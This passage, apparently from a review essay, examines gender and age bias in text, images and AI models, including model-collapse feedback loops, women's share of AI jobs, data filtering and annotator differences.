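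*Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2020) covers a longer period. It measures gender associations with career, family, science and the arts in millions of digitised books published between 1800 and 2000. The stereotypes weakened over that time, but career and science words were still more strongly associated with men.

These results support the first part of the claim, that old text carries old associations. They also show that human writing changed as women's work changed, for at least the second half of the twentieth century, so a developer who kept adding new human text would have captured much of that change.

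### An age gap that the census doesn't show

A wrong association about who does a job may once have been accurate, so it is hard to tell whether it is outdated or a distortion. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined age instead. They found no clear difference between the ages of working women and men in US figures from 2009 onwards. An occupation's share of women had no statistically significant correlation with its median age in any year from 2011 to 2023.

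*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) had examined gender but not age. For the new study, the researchers took 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, including occupations such as doctor and general roles such as neighbour. They collected the first 100 Google image results for each category in August 2020, then repeated most of the searches with "female" or "male" added. Three online workers judged the gender and age group of each face.

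In searches that didn't mention gender, women appeared younger than men by about a third of an age group. The gap was about twice as large in images from Wikipedia. These gaps don't correspond to a fixed number of years because the age groups have unequal widths, with 25 to 34 followed by 35 to 54.

To test whether people simply judge women to be younger than they are, Guilbeault and colleagues used dated photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in images from the film and television database IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. The researchers also examined collections that developers use to train face-recognition software. In one, a random sample of faces from the web, software estimated that women were 5.12 years younger than men. In total, the study covered nearly 1.4 million images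 and videos.

The women in the celebrity photographs really were younger than the men, so misjudged ages can't fully explain the age gap. The photographs represent those celebrities accurately, but they mislead when a person or program treats famous people as a sample of everyone who works.

For ordinary occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to the census. The government doesn't publish age by gender for each occupation, so the comparison uses the median ages of women and men in five broad industry groups from 2019 to 2023. In sales, women were older than men in all five years, but Google Images showed men as older. The images also reversed the census order in service work and production. In management, they showed a larger age gap than the census did in any year.

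Guilbeault told Walsh, who wrote about the study for the University of California, that online images "show the opposite of reality". That's a fair description of the sales group but too strong for the data as a whole. At the industry level, the ages in the images and in the census had a weak positive correlation of 0.13, which means that one set of figures accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

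Industry averages can also hide age differences within occupations. Suppose an industry has two jobs. In the first, women are 40 years old on average and men are 42. In the second, women are 50 and men are 52. If 80% of the women have the second job and 80% of the men have the first, the average age in the industry is 48 for women and 44 for men. Women are four years older than men across the industry, but two years younger in each job. Pictures of either job that showed women as younger than men would be accurate, but would count as a reversal in an industry-level comparison.

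The other census figures make this less likely as a general explanation. If women were several years younger than men within most occupations, jobs with more women would tend to have younger workers, unless women were also concentrated in jobs where everyone is older. The simpler explanation is that any age gap within occupations is small, though it is possible that the two effects cancelled out almost exactly every year from 2011 to 2023. Data on age by gender for each occupation would show the size of the gap directly.

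The researchers also expected the age gap to be larger in prestigious work. Men were more likely to appear older than women in images of high-status and well-paid occupations, but the correlations with status, prestige and earnings were only between 0.08 and 0.11.

Text showed a much stronger pattern. The researchers measured how closely GPT-2 Large, an openly available OpenAI model trained on web text, associated each of the 3,495 categories with men and with old age. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models, including older word embeddings and GPT-4, showed a similar pattern, with training data collected between 2013 and 2023.

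Some of this correlation may reflect rank rather than age. For the older embeddings, the words that defined the "old" end of the scale were "adult", "senior" and "elder", and "senior" also means high-ranking. A word such as "chairman" could therefore score as both male and old even if the text contained no information about chairmen's ages. Guilbeault and colleagues got the same result with longer word lists, but the longer list for old age still included "senior". The photographs avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about age.

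### From pictures to age estimates and résumés

In November 2023, Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether searching for such images affects people's beliefs. They recruited 500 people from a nationally representative US panel, of whom 459 finished. In the image condition, participants searched Google for pictures of an occupation, uploaded one and estimated the average age of people in that job. In the control condition, they searched for something unrelated, such as an apple or a guitar, before making the same kind of estimate. Each person did this for 22 of 54 occupations.

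For the same occupation, people who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man. The researchers randomised only whether people searched for occupations or for unrelated objects. Participants chose their own pictures, and someone who already imagines young programmers might choose a different picture from someone who imagines older ones. The figure is therefore not the causal effect of image searches, although one expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) treated it that way.

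Comparing the two conditions gives a smaller estimate. In the control condition, participants gave an age 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought of as mostly female than for those they thought of as mostly male. In the image condition, the gap between occupations for which participants uploaded a picture of a woman and those for which they uploaded a picture of a man was 0.84 years wider. This 0.84-year difference is probably the best available estimate of what the search added, though it compares one group's beliefs about occupations with the pictures the other group uploaded. Participants gave their estimates immediately after each search, so the experiment doesn't show how long any effect lasts.

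The control group also recommended younger ages for new hires in occupations they associated with women. The correlation between an occupation's association with men and its recommended hiring age was 0.58. These participants hadn't searched for pictures of occupations, so they already held this belief.

Guilbeault and colleagues then asked ChatGPT, using the small model GPT-4o mini, to write nearly 40,000 résumés in June 2024. Most came from making 20 requests for each pairing of 54 occupations with 32 names, half female and half male. The names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. Résumés with women's names described people who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience than those with men's names. The age difference remained when ChatGPT chose the applicant's gender.

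ChatGPT also scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Young women scored higher than young men, but scores rose faster with age for men than for women, so older men scored highest. The effect was small, with each additional year of age adding 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or less than one point over twenty years. Even a difference that small could change which applicants a recruiter sees if a tool passes on only the top few.

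This was a prompt audit followed by scoring, not a paired audit. ChatGPT graded résumés that it had written differently for women and men, so a higher score could reflect the applicant's gender or something else in the text. The census figures cover only age, so they can't show whether the gap in experience is unrealistic. GPT-4o mini is also an old model now, well behind the systems that employers could use in late 2026.

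### Outdated, exaggerated or accurate?

Researchers disagree about whether common stereotypes are accurate. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, one side, which includes the psychologist Lee Jussim, argues that stereotypes spread because they capture something observable about groups. The other side argues that many are exaggerated or false.

The occupational evidence gives the first side considerable support. Word positions predict women's share of jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the search experiment, people's estimates of the average age in each occupation correlated with census data, as did the age and gender associations in GPT-2 Large. A prejudice with no basis in the workforce wouldn't produce these results.

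But a correlation tests only part of accuracy. If women hold 30%, 50% and 70% of the posts in three jobs, and the public believes the figures are 10%, 50% and 90%, the correlation is perfect even though two of the three beliefs are wrong by 20 percentage points. Researchers can't always check for such errors, because people's ratings often aren't percentages. Chen and colleagues converted stereotype ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 into percentages by treating 1 as 0% male and 7 as 100% male. A rating of 5.5 becomes 75%, though people who gave that rating may not have thought that three quarters of the workers were men. The conversion doesn't affect the study's rankings of occupations, but it does affect any claim that a model exaggerates by a certain number of percentage points.

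Garg and colleagues tested whether the Google News text reflected stereotypes as well as the makeup of the workforce. For each occupation, they measured how far the text's gender association differed from what census figures would predict, and did the same for people's stereotype ratings. The two sets of differences had a correlation of 0.811. In the preprint of the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) included both ratings and census shares in one analysis, and only the ratings still helped to predict the text's gender associations.

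This pattern could mean that the text contains exaggerated stereotypes, but it could also appear if journalists and the public both had outdated impressions. Suppose that women's share of a job rose from 20% to 45% while the share implied by news articles and the share the public believed both stayed near 30%. Compared with the 2015 census, both would look too male by a similar amount because they were out of date. Adding women's share of each occupation in 1990 or 2000 to the analysis would help separate these explanations.

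The age gap is easier to classify because census figures from a few years earlier don't show women as younger than men, as they should if the text and images preserved a recent past. This points to a distortion rather than a lag, at least for the period since 2009. The gap could still have an older origin. For much of the early twentieth century, many American women left paid work when they married, so working women may have been younger than working men. Later generations of writers and photographers could have kept portraying women as younger after that stopped being true.

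The age gap between women and men in online images needs a different remedy from outdated occupational shares. New text should gradually correct a model that still associates law with men, because current writing about lawyers reflects women's share of the profession. But if people keep choosing pictures of young women and older men, new images will repeat the age gap however quickly developers collect them.

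*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* compared word embeddings in dozens of languages and found that stereotypes associating men with careers, mathematics and science were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. The study used translated word lists and the kind of test that Ethayarajh and colleagues criticised, so small differences between languages deserve little weight. Still, the overall pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if these stereotypes simply disappeared as economies developed.

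Evidence about people's decisions is mixed too. Guilbeault and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci in which US faculty preferred women two to one for science and engineering posts. They also cite surveys suggesting that stereotypes may affect older women less than older men. These results make it risky to infer how employers behave from the pictures a search engine returns, though they don't refute the age gap in online media.

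### What the comparisons leave open about cause

A match between text and census data doesn't show whether either affected the other. Women's entry into an occupation could change how people write about it, new writing could encourage women to enter, or a change in law or schooling could cause both. Garg and colleagues called their work exploratory in the preprint and did not try to identify a causal model. Even the sharp change in adjectives around 1970, which fits the history of the women's movement well, rests on nine embeddings and one turning point.

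Photographers decide whom to photograph, website owners decide which pictures to publish, and Google's software ranks those pictures in image search results. Guilbeault and colleagues measured the combined result of these three selections. A gap in the first 100 results could therefore exist across the whole web, or Google's ranking could have widened it.

They also describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias, but OpenAI hasn't published the training data that would be needed to check this. The 1.6-year gap is larger than the gap in the workforce, but it could be smaller than the gap in the text the model was trained on. Guilbeault said in Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* that the source is probably human-generated data, but that tracing the bias to a specific origin is hard.

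Guilbeault also told Walsh that he worries about a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people believe the false picture and then make it true. The study measured images, beliefs and résumés at different times and with different samples. It didn't track any group of people from what they saw online to whom they hired, or trace ChatGPT's résumés into a later model's training data.

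## Experiments that train models on their own output

Outsiders can't trace résumés written by ChatGPT into the training data of later models, but researchers can reproduce that loop on a small scale. They train a model, generate new training data with it, train on that data, and measure the gender gap after every round.

### Why models collapse

Repeatedly training models on their own output often damages them. Over several rounds, rare kinds of text or images disappear from the output and the rest becomes repetitive or garbled, which researchers call model collapse. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) traces it to two kinds of error: a model may be too simple to represent its training data, and any finite sample of its output leaves some things out.

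Sampling alone can remove a small minority from the training data. Suppose one biography in 1,000 is about a male dietitian, and a model that has learned this share exactly writes 1,000 biographies to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them is about a male dietitian. The next model would then have no examples to learn from, and male dietitians would stay missing from later models' output unless someone added human-written text.

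But sampling changes the gender split slowly in larger groups, and it doesn't favour either gender. If women make up 20% of the biographies for a job, their expected share in the next sample is still 20%. With 1,000 biographies per round, one gender would take about 1,000 rounds on average to disappear. When a gap grows within five or ten rounds, the cause is probably something else, such as software settings that favour likely words.

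Researchers disagree about how much model collapse matters outside experiments. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe a cycle between model and data that ends with the model collapsing. *Position* (2026) argues that the most catastrophic results often come from experiments that unrealistically replace the old training data in every round.

### Five rounds of generated biographies

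In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested how such a loop affects gender bias. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They did not balance the genders, so most of the nurses were still women.

They then ran the loop in two ways. In one, a fresh copy of the starting model trained each round on biographies written by the latest model, so bias could pass between rounds only through the text. In the other, the same model kept training on its own latest output, so changes could also build up inside the model.

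They also generated the text in two ways. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens (words or word fragments) of a human biography and wrote the rest, which left about half of each biography human-written. In few-shot generation, it received three human biographies from a profession as examples and wrote a new one.

After each round, the researchers tested the model on human-written biographies that it hadn't trained on. It had to choose between the person's real profession and a related one, such as physician for a nurse. For each profession, the equal-opportunity gap is the percentage of men the model classifies correctly minus the percentage of women.

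Suppose a model recognises 90% of male surgeons and 80% of female ones, 70% of male nurses and 90% of female ones, and 85% of both male and female poets. The gaps, male minus female, are +10, −20 and 0 percentage points. In a simple average, the positive and negative gaps would partly cancel, so Proskurina and colleagues square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives 12.9 points here.

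The table shows the results as the same model kept training. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects such as law and medicine, on which guessing scores about 25%. The last two columns show the results when the model trained repeatedly on the original human biographies.

| Extra rounds | Gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Gap, human text | MMLU, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
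| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 | – | – |

When each round started with a fresh model, the gap ended at 17.92 with seeded text and 18.90 with few-shot text. Across both loops and both kinds of text, the gap was above 13.18 in all 20 rounds of generated biographies, but below it in all four extra rounds of human text. This is good evidence that the generated text widened the gap in this model.

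It is weaker evidence of steady growth. With fresh models and seeded text, the gap went from 17.40 to 14.15 and then to 18.34 in consecutive rounds. The researchers give no margins of error, so a change of three or four points between two rounds could be noise.

With seeded text and the same model throughout, two professions also account for about two thirds of the growth in the squared gaps. The gap for nurses went from −9 to −43 points. The only wrong answer available for a nurse was "physician", so by the fifth round the model was labelling at least 43% of the male nurses as physicians. The gap for attorneys grew from 21 to 49 points in favour of men, so the model was labelling at least 49% of the female attorneys as paralegals. Without these two professions, the overall gap would have risen from 13.0 to 15.6.

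Those errors fit old stereotypes closely, but some of the other changes don't. The small gap for surgeons disappeared. Among filmmakers, the model started out recognising women and men almost equally often, but ended up recognising women 29 points more often.

### Does fairness fail first?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates well before the usual signs of collapse, and they propose using the gap as an early warning. The first round supports this, with the gap growing by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four set-ups while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points. With fresh models and few-shot text, the gap reached 19.66 by the fourth round, even though accuracy at identifying professions had risen from 80% to 83%.

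The results from later rounds are less clear. With seeded text and the same model, the gap hardly moved between the first and third rounds (15.84 and 15.90), while the MMLU score dropped from 41.97 to 35.54. The biggest jump in the gap came in the fourth round, after much of the decline in general performance.

MMLU is also a poor measure of how far collapse has progressed here. Four extra rounds of training on human biographies lowered the score to 34.57, almost as far as four rounds on seeded text did (33.82). Most of that decline therefore comes from repeatedly training a small model only on biographies.

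Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55 with seeded text. The researchers present this as progress that hid the growing bias, but they calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so it would also improve if the biographies became more predictable.

The other bias measures give mixed results. On SoFA, a test of gender stereotypes, the score rose from 0.509 to 1.020 over the five seeded rounds. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version of a sentence, the score ended slightly lower than it started. The difference in how well the model predicted women's and men's biographies went from −0.093 to −0.106, but it also went to −0.103 with human text, so generated text accounted for little of the change.

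The few-shot figures show that the gap can shrink as the model gets worse. The overall gap returned almost to its starting value, and the gap for attorneys fell from 44 points in the second round to nearly zero in the fifth. By then the model was doing no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy on professions had dropped to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have recorded an improvement, but a model that picks "attorney" for every biography would also have no gap between women and men.

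### A model that prompts itself

Bias can also change when a model is repeatedly given generated text but never retrained. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) gave 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", to Google's small model Gemma-2-2b-it. The model wrote five new instructions from each, then repeated the process with the new instructions until the third generation contained 6,250.

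The share of stereotyped instructions in such a chain should settle at a level that depends on the model and not on where the chain began. Suppose a new instruction has a 50% chance of being stereotyped if the one before it was, and a 10% chance otherwise. If 60% of the first instructions are stereotyped, the share falls to 34%, 24% and 19% over the next three generations. If only 5% are, it rises to 12%, 15% and 16%. Both chains approach 17%.

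Kattamuri and colleagues started from three levels of bias and measured it in two ways. The similarity measure counts instructions that are much closer in meaning to the male-associated starting instructions than to the female-associated ones, or the reverse. The pronoun measure is the share of gendered instructions that pair a pronoun with a stereotypical job.

| Intended starting bias | Similarity measure, start | Similarity measure, third generation | Pronoun measure, start | Pronoun measure, third generation |
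|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| 0.6 | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

On the similarity measure, the lowest level rose by 36% and the other two fell by about 26%. The researchers conclude that the model has a natural level of bias between 0.11 and 0.13 and that every chain moves towards it.

The chains did move closer together, and the distance between the highest and the lowest halved, from 0.193 to 0.094. But the highest was still at 0.203 when the experiment stopped, well above the proposed level, and three generations are too few to tell whether it would have kept falling. The low starting score of 0.080 also represents only four of the 50 instructions.

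Some of the fall may come from the measure itself, which compares each instruction with the starting set. The score will drop if the topics shift away from nurses and engineers, even if the model is as biased as before. But this can't explain the rise from the low start.

The pronoun measure rose by 71% from the low start and 24% from the middle one, and barely changed from the high one. These chains also moved closer together, but if they were approaching a common level, it was around 0.55. So the idea of a natural level may be right, but recycling could still make explicit stereotypes more common whenever the original data contains fewer of them than the model tends to produce.

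### Swapping the genders

Kattamuri and colleagues also tried gender-swapped augmentation, which adds a copy of every gendered example with the gender reversed. An instruction about a male engineer is matched with one about a female engineer, and one about a female nurse with one about a male nurse. A program that learns from both versions can no longer use gender to predict the job.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess whether an instruction was associated with men or women, and measured bias as the difference between the two probabilities it gave. Swapping cut the average score by 91%, from 0.207 to 0.018. Adding the same number of neutral instructions left the score at 0.219, so the reduction didn't come from the extra data. Removing strongly stereotyped instructions gave erratic results, and roughly doubled the bias when the starting bias was at the middle level.

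The 91% figure depends heavily on one case. Swapping reduced the score by 98.8% from the low start, 93.6% from the middle one and 31.6% from the high one, an average of 75%. Without swapping, the least biased instructions produced the most biased classifier (0.424, against 0.057 from the most biased instructions). This reversal suggests the score partly reflects how many male- and female-associated instructions each set happened to contain. Swapping evens out those numbers by design, so one would expect a large reduction. The test doesn't show that a hiring program or chatbot trained on the swapped data would treat people more equally.

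Swapping also aims at equal treatment. A developer who wanted a model's nurses to match the current workforce would need a different method.

### Adding human data

Commercial models train on a mixture of human and generated data, so the effects of training on a mixture matter more than the effects of training on generated data alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied this with political news in *Bias Amplification*. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US articles divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and then for ten generations on its own versions of those articles.

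Even after training on the balanced articles, the model produced output that was 54% right-leaning. The share rose to 68% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. When the researchers added 10% of the real articles back in every round, the right-leaning share was only 42% in the tenth generation and the text stayed readable. Keeping all the earlier training data worked about equally well.

In another run, Wang, Wu and colleagues started with only centrist articles. Putting 10% of the real articles back still prevented collapse, but the centrist share of the output rose from 73% to 88%. They count this rise as bias amplification that human data failed to stop. But all the human articles were centrist, so the output was moving towards the human data, as the recycling equations predict.

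The study also shows that perplexity can be a misleading measure of text quality. Perplexity kept improving while the articles turned into strings of repeated sentences, because repetition is easy to predict.

The researchers argue that bias and collapse have separate causes inside the model. Of its 9,216 artificial neurons (the small units that do its calculations), 3,243 changed along with bias and 1,033 with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance. This overlap is consistent with two unrelated processes but doesn't show that they are separate inside the model.

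### Faces and captions

Experiments with images show that training models on their own output can reduce the representation of men as well as that of women. Wyllie and colleagues trained chains of image generators on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which about 42% of the faces are men's. Within ten generations, men had disappeared from the output. With FairFace, a more evenly balanced collection, the pictures deteriorated badly but the shares of women and men stayed roughly stable.

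The program that assigned the gender labels may be unreliable on faces that have lost most of their detail. Still, the results fit a feedback loop that favours whichever group is larger at the start. Choosing training pictures to balance the groups slowed the loss of men from the CelebA chain but didn't keep the groups equal.

Wyllie and colleagues also built chains in which each classifier learned from labels that the previous one had assigned, much as a hiring program might learn from its own past decisions. They used red and green digits to represent two groups of people. Over 40 generations, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% and the gap between the groups' chances of getting the favourable label widened. But each classifier seemed almost perfectly accurate and fair when the researchers scored it against its predecessor's labels. A company that checks a hiring program against the program's own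 earlier decisions could miss the same kinds of problems.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested a single round on a larger scale. They replaced between 20% and 100% of about 2.8 million captioned web pictures with images from Stable Diffusion, then trained a program to match pictures with descriptions. On one test set, the gap between how well it found pictures of women and pictures of men narrowed as the share of generated images grew. Another test set showed no clear trend, and captioning programs showed no trend in gender bias. The gap between age groups widened.

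The researchers suspect that blurred faces explain some of this. Stable Diffusion often drew indistinct faces in group scenes, and a program can't learn much about gender from those. Better image generators would draw clearer faces, which would remove this accidental protection.

Tests on larger language models are still rare. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 times the size of the Qwen model, on mixtures of human data and deliberately biased generated data. Lowering the biased share improved performance on tasks only loosely related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech, but generally worsened it on directly related tasks, such as detecting misogyny.

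### When recycling amplifies and when it settles

*Data Feedback Loops* reports that how much a loop amplifies bias is closely linked to whether the model's output behaves like a sample from its training data. At a temperature below 1, the output no longer behaves like such a sample, and the effect builds up as the loop repeats.

Suppose 60% of the human text about a job describes men. Each model learns its training data exactly but writes at a temperature of 0.9, the setting Proskurina and colleagues used for seeded text. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output, the share of men reaches 67% in the fifth model's output and 76% in the tenth's. If half of the training text is always human, the share settles at about 62%. Wang, Wu and colleagues always used the most likely next word, which is the most extreme setting, so this choice may have caused part of the political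 drift.

This calculation covers only one choice, the gender of the person described. It doesn't explain why the seeded biographies widened the gap so much when about half of their text was human-written. One possibility is that the human-written half was always the opening, so the model supplied most of the detail about the person's career.

Commercial training differs from these experiments in ways that could weaken the loop. The Qwen model trained on about two million tokens of one kind of text, with no filter for bad output and no post-training to correct a skew. Commercial developers use far larger models and more varied data. They can filter and rebalance that data and correct a skew in post-training, and they keep adding human text. But generated text on the web comes from many models, and if those models share a skew, mixing their output won't cancel it.

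Training on their own output could also lead newer models, which write mostly female characters, to write even more of them. The biography experiment suggests a shift in the opposite direction for attorneys, but it tested how a model classifies people, and a model can be biased against women in classification even when most of the characters it writes are female.

The human biographies, articles and photographs in these experiments stayed the same in every round, so the results can show a model drifting away from its original data but not falling behind a changing society. To test for lock-in, researchers would have to add human text from a later year in each round and check whether the model's portrayal of work changed to match.

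## Who writes the data and builds the systems, and whether their gender matters

When a model retrains on its own output in a laboratory, nobody intervenes. At a company, people choose the training data, filter and label it, write the software, rate the model's answers, pick the tests and decide when to release the product. Someone could notice and correct an outdated gender norm at any of these steps. The claim about development teams is that most of these people are men, and that men are less likely to make the correction.

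Evidence about who writes the data and builds the systems is easy to find. Researchers have done much less to test whether the writers' and developers' gender matters, and the largest experiment on this question found no evidence that women's programs were less biased than men's.

### Counting the women in AI

WebWire's *New LinkedIn Research Finds Women Account for Just 26% of AI Hires* contains LinkedIn's own summary of two August 2026 analyses, one of US hiring and one of leadership in 27 countries. UN Women's *AI & Gender Equality* gives worldwide figures, and the World Economic Forum's *Can AI fix the gender gap in STEM?* (2025) uses LinkedIn data on skills. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) collects figures from other organisations and explains what each measures.

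| Women's share | Population | Place and year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | New hires in AI occupations | United States, 2025 | WebWire |
| 20% | New hires as head of AI | United States, 2025 | WebWire |
| 18% | New hires as "member of technical staff" | United States, 2025 | WebWire |
| 13% | Executives in AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries, 2026 | WebWire |
| 34.3% | AI professionals on LinkedIn | United States, 2025 | WomenTech Network |
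| 29.4% | LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills | International, 2025 | World Economic Forum |
| 30% | AI professionals | Worldwide | UN Women |
| 16% | AI research roles | Worldwide | UN Women |

Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, wrote that women make up 20% of heads of AI, but that figure covers only people who started the job in 2025. The 13% figure depends on LinkedIn's definition of an AI company, which is any firm where at least a tenth of the workforce has held an AI job or shown at least two AI engineering skills. That definition probably includes many firms that have never trained a large model.

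The trends also move in opposite directions. Women's share of LinkedIn members listing AI engineering skills was only 23.5% in 2018, and the gender gap has narrowed in 74 of the 75 countries in the data. But women's share of "member of technical staff" roles, a common title at AI labs, fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% in May 2026, according to WomenTech Network. These trends are compatible because many people with AI skills work outside the labs. The OECD's methodological note *LinkedIn data* states that members report their own skills, so some of the rise could come from women listing skills they already had.

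The journalist Josie Cox reported from the same LinkedIn research that women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies, compared with 13% of executive roles. The executive figure is the more relevant one for arguments about who decides what a company builds.

### Who wrote the training text

Authors are harder to count than employees, since many web pages don't name one. Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, tried anyway for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from 2020. They estimated women's share of the writing in each of its sources and weighted the estimates by how much of the training data came from each:

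$$0.60\times 19\%+0.22\times 31\%+0.16\times 50\%+0.03\times 9\%\approx 26.5\%.$$

The four terms are Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, books and Wikipedia. (The weights add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Most of these inputs are rough stand-ins. The 31% is the share of women among Reddit's users, although people who post a link usually haven't written the page behind it. The 19% for Common Crawl is an unweighted average of the figures for patents (13%), Wikipedia (9%) and journalism (37%). The total would drop to 20.5% if the whole crawl resembled Wikipedia and rise to 37.3% if it resembled journalism. Women would be in the minority either way, but the estimate of "about a quarter" is much less certain than its decimal place implies. Kuntz and Silva say the broader lesson is how many assumptions they needed, which they blame on OpenAI's limited disclosure.

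Authors' gender is easier to estimate for books because books name their authors. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) sampled 1,000 author names from each year of the twentieth century and used a language model to infer their gender. Men made up 92% of the authors in 1944 and 66% in 1998. A model trained on books from the whole century would therefore learn from a higher share of male authors than one trained on the latest books, the same kind of lag that affects women's share of occupations.

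The effect of a shortage of female authors is less clear. Kuntz and Silva cite research in which women used more pronouns than men, and in which male bloggers wrote more about politics, technology and money while female bloggers wrote more about their personal lives. A model trained mostly on men's writing may therefore cover some subjects less well and default to a more impersonal style. Neither finding shows that women's text contains fewer stereotypes about women's work. A woman writing in 1944 could easily have shared the assumptions of her time, and the date of a text may matter more than who wrote it. Training identical models on women's and men's writing from the same years would separate the effect of the author's gender from that of the date.

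### What the filters keep

Developers filter the text they collect before training on it. They often pick some reference text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and train a small program to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The program then scores every page by how closely it resembles the reference text, and developers favour the pages with the highest scores. If men wrote most of the reference text, pages on subjects that men write about could score higher.

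*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters, six for quality and four for whether a page was in English, on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, a filter trained on pages linked from Reddit retained 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers' pages. When they removed the bottom 10%, a filter trained on Wikipedia discarded 20% of the pages from people who called themselves "momma".

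Other results don't fit this apparent preference for men. The Wikipedia filter discarded the same 20% of pages from home inspectors, whose trade few people would consider female. One of the English filters strongly favoured people who called themselves "mummy". Simple rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model removed 47% of pages in a topic the researchers labelled "fashion, women", compared with 19% in law, but many low-scoring pages were shop listings with little prose. Lucy and colleagues chose not to infer anyone's gender, so the results concern topics and occupations.

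Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured the gender of the people mentioned in web text, not of the people who wrote it. They matched names in five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024 with a database of well-known people. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions.

They then applied seven filters. A list of offensive words removed about 4% of the mentions of women and 2% of the mentions of men. The researchers conclude that filtering affects women most, but the two quality filters removed a larger share of the mentions of men, and far more mentions overall than the word list did. One of them, which used Reddit-linked pages as its reference, removed 33% of the mentions of women and 44% of the mentions of men. These percentages imply that the word list would lower women's share from 21.5% to 21.2%, while this quality filter would raise it to 24.7%.

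There is evidence that filters change who appears in the data, but the findings are mixed, and neither study compared filters designed by women with filters designed by men. Designers also may not foresee what a filter will learn. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a quality filter that unintentionally favoured short sentences. Some developers now leave the judgement of quality to a language model. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the building of an Arabic model, the developers had another language model score 100,000 web pages for educational value and trained a filter on the scores. Any outdated norms in the scoring model could then affect which pages were selected, whatever the make-up of the team.

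### Labels and ratings

A program that detects sexist comments needs examples that people have labelled as sexist or not. If women and men label them differently, the gender mix of the labellers could change what the program learns. *MOS-Bias* (2026), a study of speech ratings, cites earlier research that found annotators' labels differed systematically by gender, age and cultural background in tasks such as detecting hate speech.

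How much gender matters seems to depend on the task. For *P1SCO* (2026), annotators marked comments from Reddit, YouTube and Instagram with labels such as status, power, conflict and support. Men applied more labels per comment than women, and women often chose "other" where men chose "status". The difference in which labels they chose was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with enough labels even a slight difference would be.

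*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that annotators' gender had no significant effect on whether they called a tweet sexist, a judgement where one might most expect a gap. Ethnicity had a large effect, and Black annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of white annotators. Most of the variation in judgements came from the tweets themselves, and demographic differences and unexplained error together accounted for only 8%.

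The gender of the person being judged can also skew labels. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) examined 1,001 short descriptions of events, each written about a known emotion. Five annotators guessed the emotion behind each description and were wrong 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% for female authors. Taking the majority guess, which corrects individual slips but not mistakes that most annotators make, lowered the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2% but widened the gap by about one percentage point.

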